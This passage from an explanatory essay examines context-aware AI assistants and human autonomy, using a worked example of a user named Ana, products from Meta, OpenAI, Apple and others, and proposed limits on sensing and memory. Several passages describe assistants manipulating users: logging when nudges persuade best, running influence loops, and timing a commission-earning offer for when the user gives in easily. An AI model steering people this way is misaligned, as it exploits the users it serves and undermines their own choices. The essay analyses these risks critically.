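# Context-aware AI assistants and human autonomy: proposed limits on sensing, memory and advice

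## What these assistants sense, store and say, and what autonomy means

A context-aware AI assistant uses sensors, connected accounts and stored history to fit its help to the user's situation. Apple's Siri (2011) and Amazon's Alexa (2014) mostly answered one request at a time. The assistants on sale in late 2026 keep lasting records about their users, read their email and calendars, and send them unrequested suggestions. Some also listen and watch through pendants and glasses.

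In 2025 OpenAI launched Pulse, a feature that lets ChatGPT start conversations. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, wrote that the company wanted to give everyone a level of support that only the wealthiest could afford (Axios, *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you*, 2025). Others worry about who ends up in charge. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study led from Google DeepMind, argues that the personalisation that makes assistants helpful also leaves people open to inappropriate influence, and calls for robust safeguards.

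People who want safeguards disagree about where to put them. Some would have the devices capture less. Others would allow the capture but let users control what the assistant stores, restrict the advice it may offer, or design it so that people keep exercising their own judgement. Other people see no case for special limits. Assessing these positions requires understanding how the systems work, to see what each proposal would change, and what it means for someone to be in charge of their own life, to judge whether the change is an improvement.

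### One remark, from breakfast to advice

Suppose a user named Ana wears a pendant with a microphone. At breakfast she tells her partner that she slept badly again and that some mornings she feels like quitting her job.

The pendant uses continuous sensing, which means it captures sound without waiting for a request each time. Software divides the recording by speaker and turns the speech into text. Tone is mostly lost, so a grumble and a decision can produce the same transcript. The partner's reply is recorded too, which makes him a bystander, a person captured by someone else's assistant. To limit sensing, a maker can leave the microphone off until the wearer presses a button, keep the processing on the device, or delete the audio once the text exists.

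Next, a language model reads the transcript and selects what to keep. It drops most of the breakfast conversation and saves one line, "Ana is considering leaving her job", to persistent memory, the information about a user that the assistant keeps and reuses after the session ends. That line is already stronger than what Ana said. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of such a record into steps. The system observes, writes, validates, organises, retrieves and acts, and afterwards it may update, forget, audit or roll back. Checking whether Ana meant it would belong to validation, which the survey calls "the missing gate". Across the 435 works coded for the survey, research focused more on accumulating and retrieving records than on governing them or giving them up.

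Overnight, a scheduled job merges the new line with older records of a search for notice periods, three cancelled lunches and a recruiter's email that Ana opened twice. The result is a behavioural model, the assistant's stored or computed picture of her habits, traits and likely reactions. In some products, this is a set of text files that a language model keeps rewriting. Meta's personal agent, Muse, works much like this, according to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), for which the magazine analysed the agent's internal instructions. Every hour, Muse updates its pages on the user and on the people who appear in the user's chats and email, with notes on how they met, what they share and what they quarrel about. Every night, it analyses the day's conversations. Its instructions direct it to infer the user's goals, including those the user has "not said out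 loud". Meta did not dispute the findings.

Merging memories into a summary solves a problem with ChatGPT's older memory, which was a list of separate items that went stale and could conflict. OpenAI's example, reported in Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT’s memory works*, is a list that holds both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". The system that replaced the older memory in June 2026 continually rewrites a broader summary instead. Memories are harder to trace in this summary because it blends many sources, whereas users could read the list line by line and delete entries. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* also warns that the version users see may leave out details and sources that the system still draws on.

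Limits on memory cover what the system may write down, what it may infer, how long it keeps the result, and who can see or erase it. Erasure is laborious because one fact is stored in several places. OpenAI tells users who want to remove something from ChatGPT to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first mentioned it, and any file or connected app that also contains it. A separate button, "Don't mention this again", reduces future references but doesn't delete the source.

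A week later Ana's manager emails her about a performance review. The model cannot read everything in the store, so the system searches for relevant passages. A common method converts each stored passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system does the same for the new email, finds the nearest matches, and copies them into the text that the model reads before writing. The breakfast line now appears next to the manager's email as if both were equally reliable. Similarity in meaning is a poor guide to whether a passage is true or current, and Ding and colleagues point out that a summary from months ago can override new evidence simply because it ranks higher in the search.

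To speak first, the assistant also needs a trigger, a stored condition that starts it working without a request, such as an hour of the day, a price change or an email from a certain sender. Here the trigger is the manager's email. The assistant sends a message to Ana's phone that mentions her review on Thursday and that she has been thinking about leaving, lists two openings near her home, and offers to draft an application. This is proactive advice, a suggestion the assistant makes without being asked. The assistant can also add her reaction to the record, whether she taps the message or swipes it away. TIME found an example of such a note in Muse's prompts: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Critics call it an influence loop when a system uses such notes to shape its next attempt. Limits on advice would govern when the assistant may speak up, on which subjects, in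 whose interest, and whether it must tell Ana that the suggestion came from something she said over breakfast.

The earlier a limit falls in this chain, the less anyone has to trust the later steps, and the more help the user gives up. If the pendant is off, the breakfast line is never recorded and nobody can misuse it, but Ana also loses the transcript of what her doctor told her on Tuesday. A limit on advice alone spares her the unwanted job listings, but the dossier remains, and the company, a thief or a court may still use it.

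### What is on sale in late 2026

Memory and unprompted speech reached the market separately. ChatGPT gained memory in 2024. In an example from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, it uses a detail from an earlier chat to suggest a jellyfish in a party hat for a birthday card. Pulse followed in September 2025 and used chats, email and calendars to start conversations. The personal agents of autumn 2026 combine both features and can also take actions.

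Meta released Muse to adults in the United States on September 8, 2026, as Ortutay reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced Muse's arrival in the European Union in December. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. It runs on a virtual machine, in effect a private computer in Meta's cloud, where it can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate. What it reads depends on which apps the user connects, and the user decides whether it may only read email or also send it.

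Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes several precautions. The agent checks with the user before it sends an email or buys anything, a second program on the same machine must approve anything sent to the internet, and Meta keeps users' conversations out of its advertising systems. But users have to opt out if they do not want their interactions to train Meta's models. Muse is also designed to make unprompted suggestions. Meta advertises that it can act on details a person mentioned only once, such as by recalling friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations.

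The isolation of each user's machine has an arguably modest gap. The agents remove names and then send Meta general lessons from their conversations, which TIME found can include when nudges persuade best. Meta has promised a version encrypted with a key that only the user holds, but it was not yet available in early October.

TIME reported on October 6 that, four weeks after its release, Muse had 4 million users and more than 5 million downloads and had reached first place in the US App Store.

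OpenAI launched Dots on September 29, 2026 for its most expensive personal plan and extended it to ChatGPT Plus on December 2. Each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese text of the launch announcement. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and then learns how the user likes to work. The user, who must be an adult, chooses what the dot may do alone and can pause it at any time. The default for company accounts has changed, and since November 18 dots have been available to staff in eligible workspaces unless an administrator opts out.

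The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are mostly small and welcome. A dot detects an unexpected rise in an internet bill, or finds that a television the user bought weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once the user approves. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), a technology reporter and self-described sceptic about agents, says she set up a dot on a whim and, without typing anything further, began to receive observations that amazed her. This is one person's impression, but it is the experience the product is meant to provide. OpenAI is also working on dots that join meetings, take notes and answer questions privately, which would bring other people's speech into the record.

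Far more people come across these mechanisms in ordinary ChatGPT, which had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025 by OpenAI's count. Since May 2026, the default model has drawn on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user has connected it, Gmail, as Axios reported in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Users can turn memory off, but their old chats remain, and the system may form new memories from them if users turn memory back on. OpenAI may also train its models on chats and memories from personal accounts while the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. By default, it does not train on data from business and school workspaces, and the newer memory system is off in its healthcare product.

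A smaller group of users builds its own assistants. MK's *Your AI agent will run your errands* describes Danny John Kurian, a consultant in Bengaluru who runs the open-source agent OpenClaw. One module summarises his Gmail, another vacuums chosen rooms, and a third, still in development, tracks the expiry dates of his groceries. Such agents can run on the owner's hardware, and the owner can edit a text file that sets the agent's values and when it must ask before acting. Kurian has roughly the control over his assistant that some reformers want everyone to have, but he has to do the technical work himself.

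Wearables give these assistants cameras and microphones. Meta sells camera glasses under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands, and their manufacturer, EssilorLuxottica, reported sales of more than seven million pairs in 2025. The wearer takes photos and video with a button or a spoken command, and can ask the built-in assistant about whatever is in view. In April 2025 Meta changed the defaults so that the camera-based AI features stay on unless the owner disables the wake phrase. It also removed the setting that let owners opt out of having their voice recordings stored. Meta can keep these recordings for up to a year unless the owner deletes them sooner. The company has said that Muse is coming to its glasses, which would combine the dossier with a camera at eye level.

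Listening pendants and wristbands are a smaller business, but they sense more. The Friend pendant listens all day and comments by text message. Bee, a wristband whose maker Amazon bought in 2025, turns the day's conversations into summaries and to-do lists. Bee discarded the audio but kept the transcript, which limits the risk of leaked recordings but still leaves a record of what people said.

### What an AGI assistant would change

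An AGI assistant is a context-aware assistant built on artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. The companies say they aim to build something close to it. In an essay that Ortutay quotes, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised everyone an agent that understands "you, your goals, and everything you care about" and works around the clock on the user's relationships, health, career and finances. In 2024, Gabriel and colleagues already expected that people would turn to assistants when making long-term plans or choosing life goals.

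With more capable models, the steps from recording Ana's breakfast to giving her advice would stay the same, but their relative importance would change. A more capable model needs less data to reach the same conclusion. It might infer from Ana's calendar and the length of her replies to her manager that she wants to leave, so a rule against recording breakfast would protect her less than it does now. Crude memory mistakes, such as the marathon and the ankle, would become less of a risk. But the assistant's picture of Ana might be more accurate than her own, and she would be in no position to correct it.

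Of sensing, memory and advice, advice changes most as assistants become more accurate. When an assistant is often wrong, it is prudent for people to rely on their own judgment. Once it is usually right about mortgages, symptoms and difficult colleagues, ignoring it has a downside. A person who always follows it may be acting reasonably, but may also have less and less say in how their life goes. The assistant's accuracy does not settle whether that is a loss, so the argument has to rely more on the idea of autonomy.

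### Four conditions of autonomy

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and designers use it loosely. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers on human-computer interaction published between 1990 and 2022. Some authors meant the feeling that one's own action caused a result, some meant actual influence over a situation, and some meant the sense that outcomes fit one's values. Few gave a definition. In practice, a person can have autonomy in one sense but not another. Someone who approves every email that an agent drafts can veto any of them and probably feels in control, but may have had no part in deciding that the emails were worth sending.

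For the purpose of judging limits on assistants, autonomy is a person's ability to form, revise and act on aims they endorse, with adequate options and without others controlling them. The endorsement condition comes from Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin. The other three conditions follow Joseph Raz, who argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous life requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence.

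**Aims the person endorses on reflection.** Frankfurt observed in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) that people have desires about their desires. His unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he does not endorse. Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), emphasized the capacity to reflect critically on one's wants and to accept them or try to change them. Because someone else can rig that reflection, he also required procedural independence, meaning that the endorsement must not result from manipulation or deception.

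An assistant can support this condition by reminding Ana, just before she accepts a standing late meeting, that she told it she wants to be home by six. It undermines the condition if it mistakes her breakfast grumble for an aim and keeps showing her job listings until leaving her job feels like her own plan. She would say she endorses the plan by then, so a better test is whether she would still endorse it after learning how it came about. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers, treats identity and authorship as an area of risk separate from agency. Cases like Ana's show why, because nobody has blocked any of her choices, yet it is unclear whether the plan is hers.

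**Competence to judge.** A person needs enough understanding and skill to weigh the choice they face. They don't have to be an expert, and they can take advice as long as they can tell roughly when to doubt it. If an assistant explains how two pension schemes differ and shows Ana which assumption most affects the result, she is better able to choose. She may be unable to spot a bad recommendation if the assistant always just tells her what to choose. Whether people do lose skills this way has to be tested by experiment.

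Raz argued that autonomy requires **adequate options**, and he illustrated this with two invented lives. A man trapped in a pit has food and may decide when to eat or which ear to scratch, but nothing larger. A woman on an island is hunted by a wild beast, so every choice she makes is about survival. Both have choices, but neither is autonomous, because autonomy depends on how varied and significant the choices are rather than how many there are. An assistant widens Ana's options when it finds a sabbatical scheme she had never heard of. It narrows them when it shows her only the three jobs its model predicts she will accept. It can also narrow them without sending her any message. Ding and colleagues note that a stored preference can silently set the defaults for a later action, so a search may exclude other cities because of something Ana said two years ago.

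**Freedom from another's control.** For Raz, coercion and manipulation both subject one person's will to another's, even when the victim keeps plenty of options. The controller here is usually not the assistant but whoever sets its goals or can read its files, such as the company, an employer or a jealous partner. An assistant protects Ana when it points out that a recruiter's 24-hour deadline is a pressure tactic. It becomes an instrument of control if its maker earns a commission on job placements and it sends her the offer after ten at night because its notes show that she gives in more easily then. This method is wrong even if the job suits her, so satisfaction surveys would tend to miss the problem.

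The conditions do not always favour the same limit. The largest group of papers in the review by Bennett and colleagues (33) dealt with ageing and accessibility, where autonomy often meant keeping up family ties and living independently. Someone with early dementia may be able to follow her own plans only because a device has listened all day and can tell her what she agreed to that morning, but the same recording gives whoever manages her account a great deal of power over her.

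## The case for capturing less

Some critics of context-aware assistants would limit what the sensors record in the first place, so that nobody has a recording to misuse. They appeal to data minimisation, the rule that a company may collect and keep only the data it needs for a stated purpose. Ana's pendant fails that standard because nothing she wanted at breakfast required a transcript of her partner's replies.

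### Why absence is safer than a promise

A court cannot order a company to hand over audio that it doesn't have, and a thief cannot steal it. Apple makes a similar argument about Audio Intelligence, a set of features it announced in September 2026 that use the microphones in its watches. It assures customers that there is "no recording to share, forward, or produce", whoever asks, because the watch never makes one.

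Recorded footage reaches more people than its owners expect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, warns in its guide to Meta's camera glasses that none of the AI features run on the glasses themselves, so using them sends footage to Meta. Swedish newspapers found hired workers reviewing and labelling such footage, some of which showed people naked, having sex or using the bathroom. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that reviewers in Kenya watched intimate moments. Meta says that its terms allow human review and that it first filters the material to remove identifying details. The wearers had accepted those terms, but the people they filmed may not have known the terms existed.

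Campaigners also distrust promises because companies can revise them. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* warns that a software update or a new policy can change what data a company processes, and where. Amazon, for example, moved all processing of requests to its Alexa+ assistant onto its own servers, and in 2025 Meta removed the opt-out from storing voice recordings. Both changes applied to devices that people already owned.

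Forgetting used to happen by default because storage was expensive. Speech stays intelligible at 16 kilobits a second, so recording all sixteen waking hours would take about 115 megabytes a day, or 42 gigabytes a year. A one-terabyte drive would hold nearly 24 years of it. Transcripts of nonstop talk at 150 words a minute over the same hours would take up roughly a third of a gigabyte a year. A camera that took one 100-kilobyte photo every five seconds would add about 420 gigabytes a year. Storage is now cheap enough that makers can choose whether to delete recordings or keep them.

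Captured data can also help a company steer the wearer of smart glasses. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) compares this process to a thermostat, which needs a thermometer to regulate a room. In the paper's example, the glasses' cameras, microphones and eye trackers measure how the wearer reacts, and an AI model adjusts its pitch until she walks into the sponsor's shop. Without those sensors, the system could still advertise, but it could not detect reactions such as her pupils contracting. The argument is weaker for an assistant on a phone, which could still measure reactions from taps, replies and purchases if capture were limited.

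### People who never agreed

A wearer can weigh these risks against the convenience, but people nearby, such as Ana's partner at breakfast, don't get that choice. EFF observes that someone who notices a stranger recording them has to ask the stranger to stop, which can easily turn awkward or confrontational. Also for EFF, Klosowski (2026) argues in *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)* that a person's privacy now depends more than ever on the choices of strangers, colleagues, family and friends. He names Apple's watches and Amazon's Bee alongside the camera glasses. People in public accept that others will see them, but in EFF's view this does not make it acceptable to "catalog and identify everyone". Contextual integrity, a broader version of that view from philosophy, holds that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting in which people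 shared it.

Survey evidence suggests that bystanders mind being recorded. In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 525 people in China about camera glasses, 232 as current or potential wearers and 293 as bystanders, using imagined scenes that varied by place and by whether the wearer and bystander knew each other. Bystanders wanted more control over the sharing of footage, and more prior consent, than wearers were willing to give. The gap widened in sensitive places, where 65 to 90 percent of bystanders said they would take some defensive action. Answers about imagined scenes don't reliably predict behaviour, and norms outside China may differ. But one would expect a gap in this direction, since the wearer decides whether to record and the bystander bears the exposure.

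Bystanders also benefit least from limits on memory and advice. Memory controls and any right to refuse advice belong to the account holder. The partner has no account and cannot see what the pendant's software wrote about him. Waldo, an expert who spoke to Fortune (2026), made a similar complaint about camera glasses: "They're making it safe for the consumer."

### What each limit would cost

The simplest limit is to capture only when the user asks, as Meta's glasses do for photos and video. But people rarely know in advance which remark they will want back. Apple's Live Rewind reduces this problem. When the wearer double-presses the watch's crown, the screen shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text, which disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it. This requires the microphone to be running all along and the watch to hold those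 seconds of sound already, so the wearer's request controls only what the screen shows.

Siri Recap, from the same set of features, takes notes throughout the day and discards the audio after processing it. The watch sends encrypted audio to a sealed-off part of the iPhone's chip, which transcribes it and removes filler, repetition and signs of tone. The phone then sends Apple's servers a text less than half as long as the transcript. The servers return a brief summary and, according to Apple, keep nothing. Users can set summaries to be deleted automatically within seven days. The summaries do not attribute remarks to speakers, but they may include names said aloud.

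The drawback of keeping only a summary is that nobody can check it against a recording later. Apple warns that the summary may omit important details or get them wrong, and advises users to confirm them with the people involved. If a summary says Ana plans to resign when she was only grumbling, nobody can replay the conversation to catch the mistake.

Rosenberg would require companies to discard behavioural data. Augmented-reality glasses have to track where the wearer is and what she is doing, he argues, but their makers "do not need to retain this data and should not be allowed to". Under this rule, the glasses could still warn her about a step or translate a menu, but they could not learn over months which sales tactics work on her. They could still read and exploit her reactions within one conversation, so Rosenberg also proposes a ban on real-time influence loops. The retention rule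 would be a serious problem for an assistant sold on getting to know its user because, read strictly, it would rule out much of the behavioural model.

The rule would also have to cover any data that software extracts from the footage. Meta is reportedly testing a prototype that would delete its photos and audio but might upload data derived from them. Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* warns that this data could still describe the faces, conversations, relationships and daily routines of people who never bought the glasses.

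Privacy International asks companies to process data on the user's own device as far as possible. This keeps the data from the company's staff and from anyone who serves the company with a court order, though not from a jealous partner who knows the passcode. The user gives up computing power in exchange. Privacy International concedes that some tasks are probably too demanding for a personal device, and Apple's design sends condensed transcripts to a server for the final summary. Some useful work can still run on the device. Apple's *Myna Third-Party Participant Notice* describes an internal tool that transcribes and summarises meetings entirely on an employee's machine and keeps only the summary. Apple also promises that participants will hear about the tool before the meeting.

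Emotion sensing means inferring someone's mood from facial expression, voice, eye movements, posture or vital signs. Rosenberg wants limits on tracking and using such data, and wants users clearly told whenever a device monitors their reactions. Without emotion sensing, an assistant would be less tactful. It might suggest a party to someone close to tears, or mistake Ana's sigh for a plan. A ban would also not keep mood fully private, because a language model can infer a good deal about it from words alone. It would still protect signals people don't know they are giving off, such as a faster pulse.

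Face recognition would spare people the embarrassment of forgetting a colleague's name, and it has more important uses for blind people. EFF opposes any use of it in glasses, arguing that it "would obliterate the privacy of everyone". In 2024 two Harvard students streamed images from Meta's glasses to a face search engine and obtained strangers' names, addresses and telephone numbers. Meta replied that almost any camera could feed the same software. That is true, so a limit on glasses alone would not stop a determined stalker, though most people notice when someone points a phone at them.

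Devices could also stop capturing in certain places, such as changing rooms and clinics. Apple lets wearers schedule Siri Recap by time and location, but the wearer still decides. A venue could enforce the rule by broadcasting a signal to devices, but Wang and colleagues note that devices can ignore it if their makers have not adopted the standard. If the device relies on its own map instead, it has to track its location. The rule may also prevent recording where it is most useful, as at Ana's doctor's office.

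### A light on the frame

Visible signals alert people nearby to capture without stopping it. Meta's glasses have a white LED on the front, advertised as "a light you can't miss", that blinks when the wearer takes a photo or video. From the second generation on, covering the light disables the camera. In July 2026 Meta (2026) announced an update that also disables the camera if someone has tampered with the light or destroyed it, which removes an obvious way to film secretly.

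Whether bystanders notice the light is less certain than either side suggests. Meta reports "significant testing" to make it visible by day but gives no figures. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), a study of YouTube videos, found users complaining that the light was hard to see in daylight and that many bystanders did not know what it meant. One user, whose fiancée disliked phone photos, liked how "sneaky" the glasses were because she never noticed them. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, says in its *AI wearables want to remember everything*, "It's small, and people might not notice it."

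This evidence is mostly testimony, much of it from wearers. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the research, points out that one study of camera-glasses wearers collected their accounts of bystanders but did not measure how often bystanders detect recording. A simple, direct test would be to send wearers into a café on bright and dull days and ask the other customers afterwards what they saw. Such measurements appear to be scarce, so Meta is relying on a light whose failure rate is unknown.

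Stronger signals can be disruptive or impractical. Wang and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers and experienced users about twelve protective technologies, and concluded that signals that inform bystanders also disrupt the occasion. Meta rejected a shutter sound loud enough to hear from a distance as impractical. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* describes a research system called BystandARIA, in which the bystander signals to the glasses by carrying a flickering LED. Software that reads the glasses' camera feed detects the LED and changes whether it blurs faces. In controlled tests it detected the signal with 85 percent accuracy, but lighting, distance and movement affected the result. The system also requires bystanders to carry a device to protect themselves from other people's glasses.

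A more basic problem is that the light may stay off. Meta's description of the LED covers photos and videos captured "for your gallery". Biometric Update noted in July that this wording does not cover cases where the camera feeds an AI service without saving a picture. In September, *Meta's smart glasses privacy defense falters* (Kimery, 2026) reported that the AI on Meta's glasses can analyse the surroundings through the camera without triggering the light.

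The prototype that discards raw footage would widen this gap. According to the Financial Times, whose report Quiroz-Gutierrez summarises, these "super-sensing" glasses would collect audio continuously and take photos every few seconds, so that wearers could later ask what they had seen or heard. Executives discussed leaving the LED off during recording. The plans may change, and Meta does not comment on prototypes. If the company released such glasses with the LED off, deleting the raw footage would give bystanders some protection, but they would no longer be warned that they were being recorded.

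Apple's watch has a similar imbalance. Live Rewind, which retrieves 15 seconds of speech, sounds a chime even when the watch is on silent. Siri Recap can listen for hours, and the blog post *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* (2026) criticizes it for giving people nearby no visible indicator and no way to refuse. Apple asks wearers to consider the people around them.

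### NameTag, or what an update can add

In June 2026 WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that Meta had put an unreleased feature called NameTag into the phone app for its glasses. NameTag would identify people in the camera's view and alert the wearer. The code converted faces into biometric signatures, stored unrecognised faces locally and had been in the app since January, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). Meta had meanwhile told the public that it was still "thinking through" face recognition.

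One day after the report, Meta released a version of the app without the code. WIRED reported that more than 50 million phones had the app by then. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, described the feature as exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). The company denied that the timing was related to the report.

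The code was dormant, and Meta never released the feature to users. Quintin and Alajaji (2026), in *VICTORY*, credited public outcry with the code's removal. The episode shows that scrutiny can work, but it depended on journalists analysing the app's code. Biometric Update adds that Meta's licence for an outside supplier's face-recognition technology reportedly stayed active. Millions of people already owned glasses with the necessary camera, so Meta could have gone from taking pictures to naming strangers with software alone. Passers-by could not have told from a blinking light whether the glasses were only taking pictures or also identifying them.

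Limits in hardware are harder to reverse than limits in software. In September 2026, Meta released audio-only glasses (Kashif, 2026, *Meta Releases New 'Audio-Only' Glasses To Combat Privacy Concerns*). An update might change what the glasses do with sound, but it cannot enable them to capture anyone's face.

### Would people still buy the devices?

Opponents of capture limits say the limits disable functions people pay for. Privacy International accepts part of their premise, that an assistant becomes more useful with access to more data. The opponents are right about some functions. A device that deletes sound cannot play back what a landlord promised in March. Without face recognition, it cannot supply a forgotten name. If it retains nothing, it cannot detect that its user sleeps badly before performance reviews.

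Many other functions, such as translation, directions, describing what is in view and alerting the user to a siren, need only the last few seconds of data. Some need a record, but a brief one is enough. A person who wants to remember a meeting mostly wants to know what everyone agreed. Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026) contrasts Apple's approach with gadgets that record entire conversations. Apple's approach is still unproven. Siri Recap was scheduled as a beta for late 2026, in English, for adults with recent iPhones and initially outside the European Union, so there is little evidence yet of whether people find the summaries good enough. Sales of Meta's glasses are better evidence. Millions of people bought them although the camera takes pictures only on request, so continuous capture was not what persuaded those buyers.

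A harder objection is that limits on sensors do not cover data that arrives by other routes. Ana's job search would show up in her inbox even if the pendant stayed in a drawer. But switching off the microphone would still protect her partner's side of the breakfast conversation, which he never put in an email.

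## The case for memory that the user governs

Ana chose to connect her inbox and calendar to the assistant, and people who favour user-governed memory don't object to that in itself. A diary can hold more secrets than a police file, yet we don't usually advise diarists to write less. Supporters of this view care about who can read the record, correct it and decide what it is for.

*Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has drifted from her stated goals for weeks. An assistant that answers to her can point this out, while one that answers to a platform can use the same information to target advertising at the drift. Meta, Google and OpenAI are exploring advertising on their chatbots, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy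 & Technology told Axios that companies will struggle not to profit from the information their assistants hold unless strong privacy rules stop them.

A philosophical argument supports protecting the student's version. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook and uses it as other people use their memory. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind because he always has it with him, finds things in it easily, trusts what he finds, and accepted each entry himself at some point. They were less sure that the last condition was necessary. Ana's assistant could meet the first two conditions, but she never accepted, or even saw, the line about leaving her job. If she could read and correct the record, it might work like Otto's notebook instead of only describing her to whoever holds it.

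### Notes with an author and a date

The simplest design is a set of plain text files that the user can open. In *nanoMuse*, Liu, Liu and Zhang (2026) describe an open-source agent that keeps its memory this way on the phone. One file is about the user, another holds facts that apply across conversations, and a dated diary records events.

They propose that each line should also carry the name of the model that wrote it, the date, and the model's confidence level. Ana's entry might then read "may be considering leaving her job; small transcription model, 3 November, low confidence". A stronger model that opened the file in January could identify this as an old guess. Whenever a new question overlapped an old line, the model would check the line against current evidence, then mark it as confirmed, updated or doubtful. If Ana added "I complain about work when I sleep badly", her line would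 outrank any line a model wrote. This ranking applies only between stored lines and does not address cases where memory overrides a present instruction, a failure known as relational schema lock-in.

nanoMuse does not have these labels yet. Its software records when a line changed and lets the user undo the change, but a strong model still reads a weak model's guess as fact. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop with the Gates Foundation, Mozilla and AWS, recommends similar labels. It also calls for a strict separation between what users declare and what models infer, so that a passing phase does not harden into an identity.

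Commercial products offer parts of this. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, the company's assistant, Claude, keeps its memories in short files that users can read, edit or delete, and a correction applies to every later conversation. But the files do not show users when the assistant uses them. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, complained in 2025 that ChatGPT inserted details of earlier conversations at the start of every new one. He preferred Claude's approach, which at the time was to display each search of past chats as it happened.

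### Widening and narrowing the view

Talebirad and colleagues would let users adjust the assistant's sources as well as its files. Ana might begin by connecting only her calendar. If the plans she gets are useful, she adds the sleep data from her watch. If the assistant then mentions her poor sleep in a draft to her manager, she restricts its access to that data or cuts it off. Talebirad and colleagues call this loop cooperative observation. When Ana cuts off a source, the change has to apply to the summaries, credentials, queued actions and backups that depend on it, or the assistant will keep using data she has withdrawn.

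A result from information theory explains why she might share more in the first place. Let S be Ana's actual state, including her goals, deadlines and mood. Let H be everything the assistant has observed about her, and A the action it takes. Since the assistant's only knowledge of Ana comes from H,

I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The assistant cannot fit its actions to Ana more closely than its history of her allows. A better model can get more out of that history but cannot add facts about her that it lacks. The inequality gives only a ceiling, however. It does not show that any particular assistant is close to it, and an action can reflect Ana's state accurately without doing her any good.

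For that reason, Talebirad and colleagues separate immediate approval, which the assistant can observe, from reflective benefit, the user's later, more considered view of whether the help was worth having. They call an expansion of access cooperative if the user controls it and reflective benefit improves, and extractive if access or engagement grows without that improvement. Continued use does not prove that an expansion is either one. This is close to Dworkin's test of autonomy and just as hard to apply at the time, because Ana may need months to find out whether the advice was good.

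### Expiry, separate memories and export

An expiry date makes forgetting the default again. A memory store mixes lasting facts with passing ones, and a single time limit suits neither. Ana's penicillin allergy should stay for life, while a remark at breakfast could lapse within a week unless she renews it. Anthropic has a cruder version. When an organisation sets its own retention period for chats, Claude deletes any memory entry that nobody has updated within that period, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

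Separate memories for work, health and family would stop the assistant from carrying facts between them. In Stanford HAI's design, a control layer between the memory store and every application releases only what a task needs. A pupil who changes mathematics programs can pass on her algebra scores without the rest of her profile. Claude's projects each have their own memory, but by default the assistant also uses the main account memory inside a project and can refer to project memories outside it, so the user must change a setting to separate them fully. In August 2026 Anthropic moved further towards pooling when it merged the memories of its chat and task-running products. Pooling is attractive because different parts of a person's life affect one another. If Ana's sleep records are kept separate from her work calendar, the assistant cannot suggest moving a performance review to a better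 day.

Export lets dissatisfied users switch assistants without starting again, which gives the company a reason to treat them well. In March 2026, Google launched a tool for bringing memories from other assistants into Gemini. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, examines the tool's demonstration, in which the user pastes in a log whose text describes it as "a durable synthesis" of someone's stored memories. He observes that a system, rather than a person, put the synthesis together from months of passing remarks.

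If the log omits dates and confidence levels, the new assistant receives the old one's guesses as facts. Stanford HAI therefore wants a common format that separates what users said from what the assistant inferred, but it concedes that the platforms best placed to build such a format also profit from keeping users' records where they are. Legal rights to portability exist, but the technical means to make them useful do not yet exist at scale. Exporting the log only copies it, so Ana still has to get the original deleted.

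### How FENCE keeps a disclosure out of memory

People often need to tell an assistant something they don't want it to keep. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 such incidents from 146 people and sorted the information into 15 categories. These include health and finances, which are familiar from privacy law, but also less familiar categories such as negative self-image and tensions with colleagues. One distinction matches Ana's case: a person may be happy for an assistant to remember where they work, but not that they are looking for another job.

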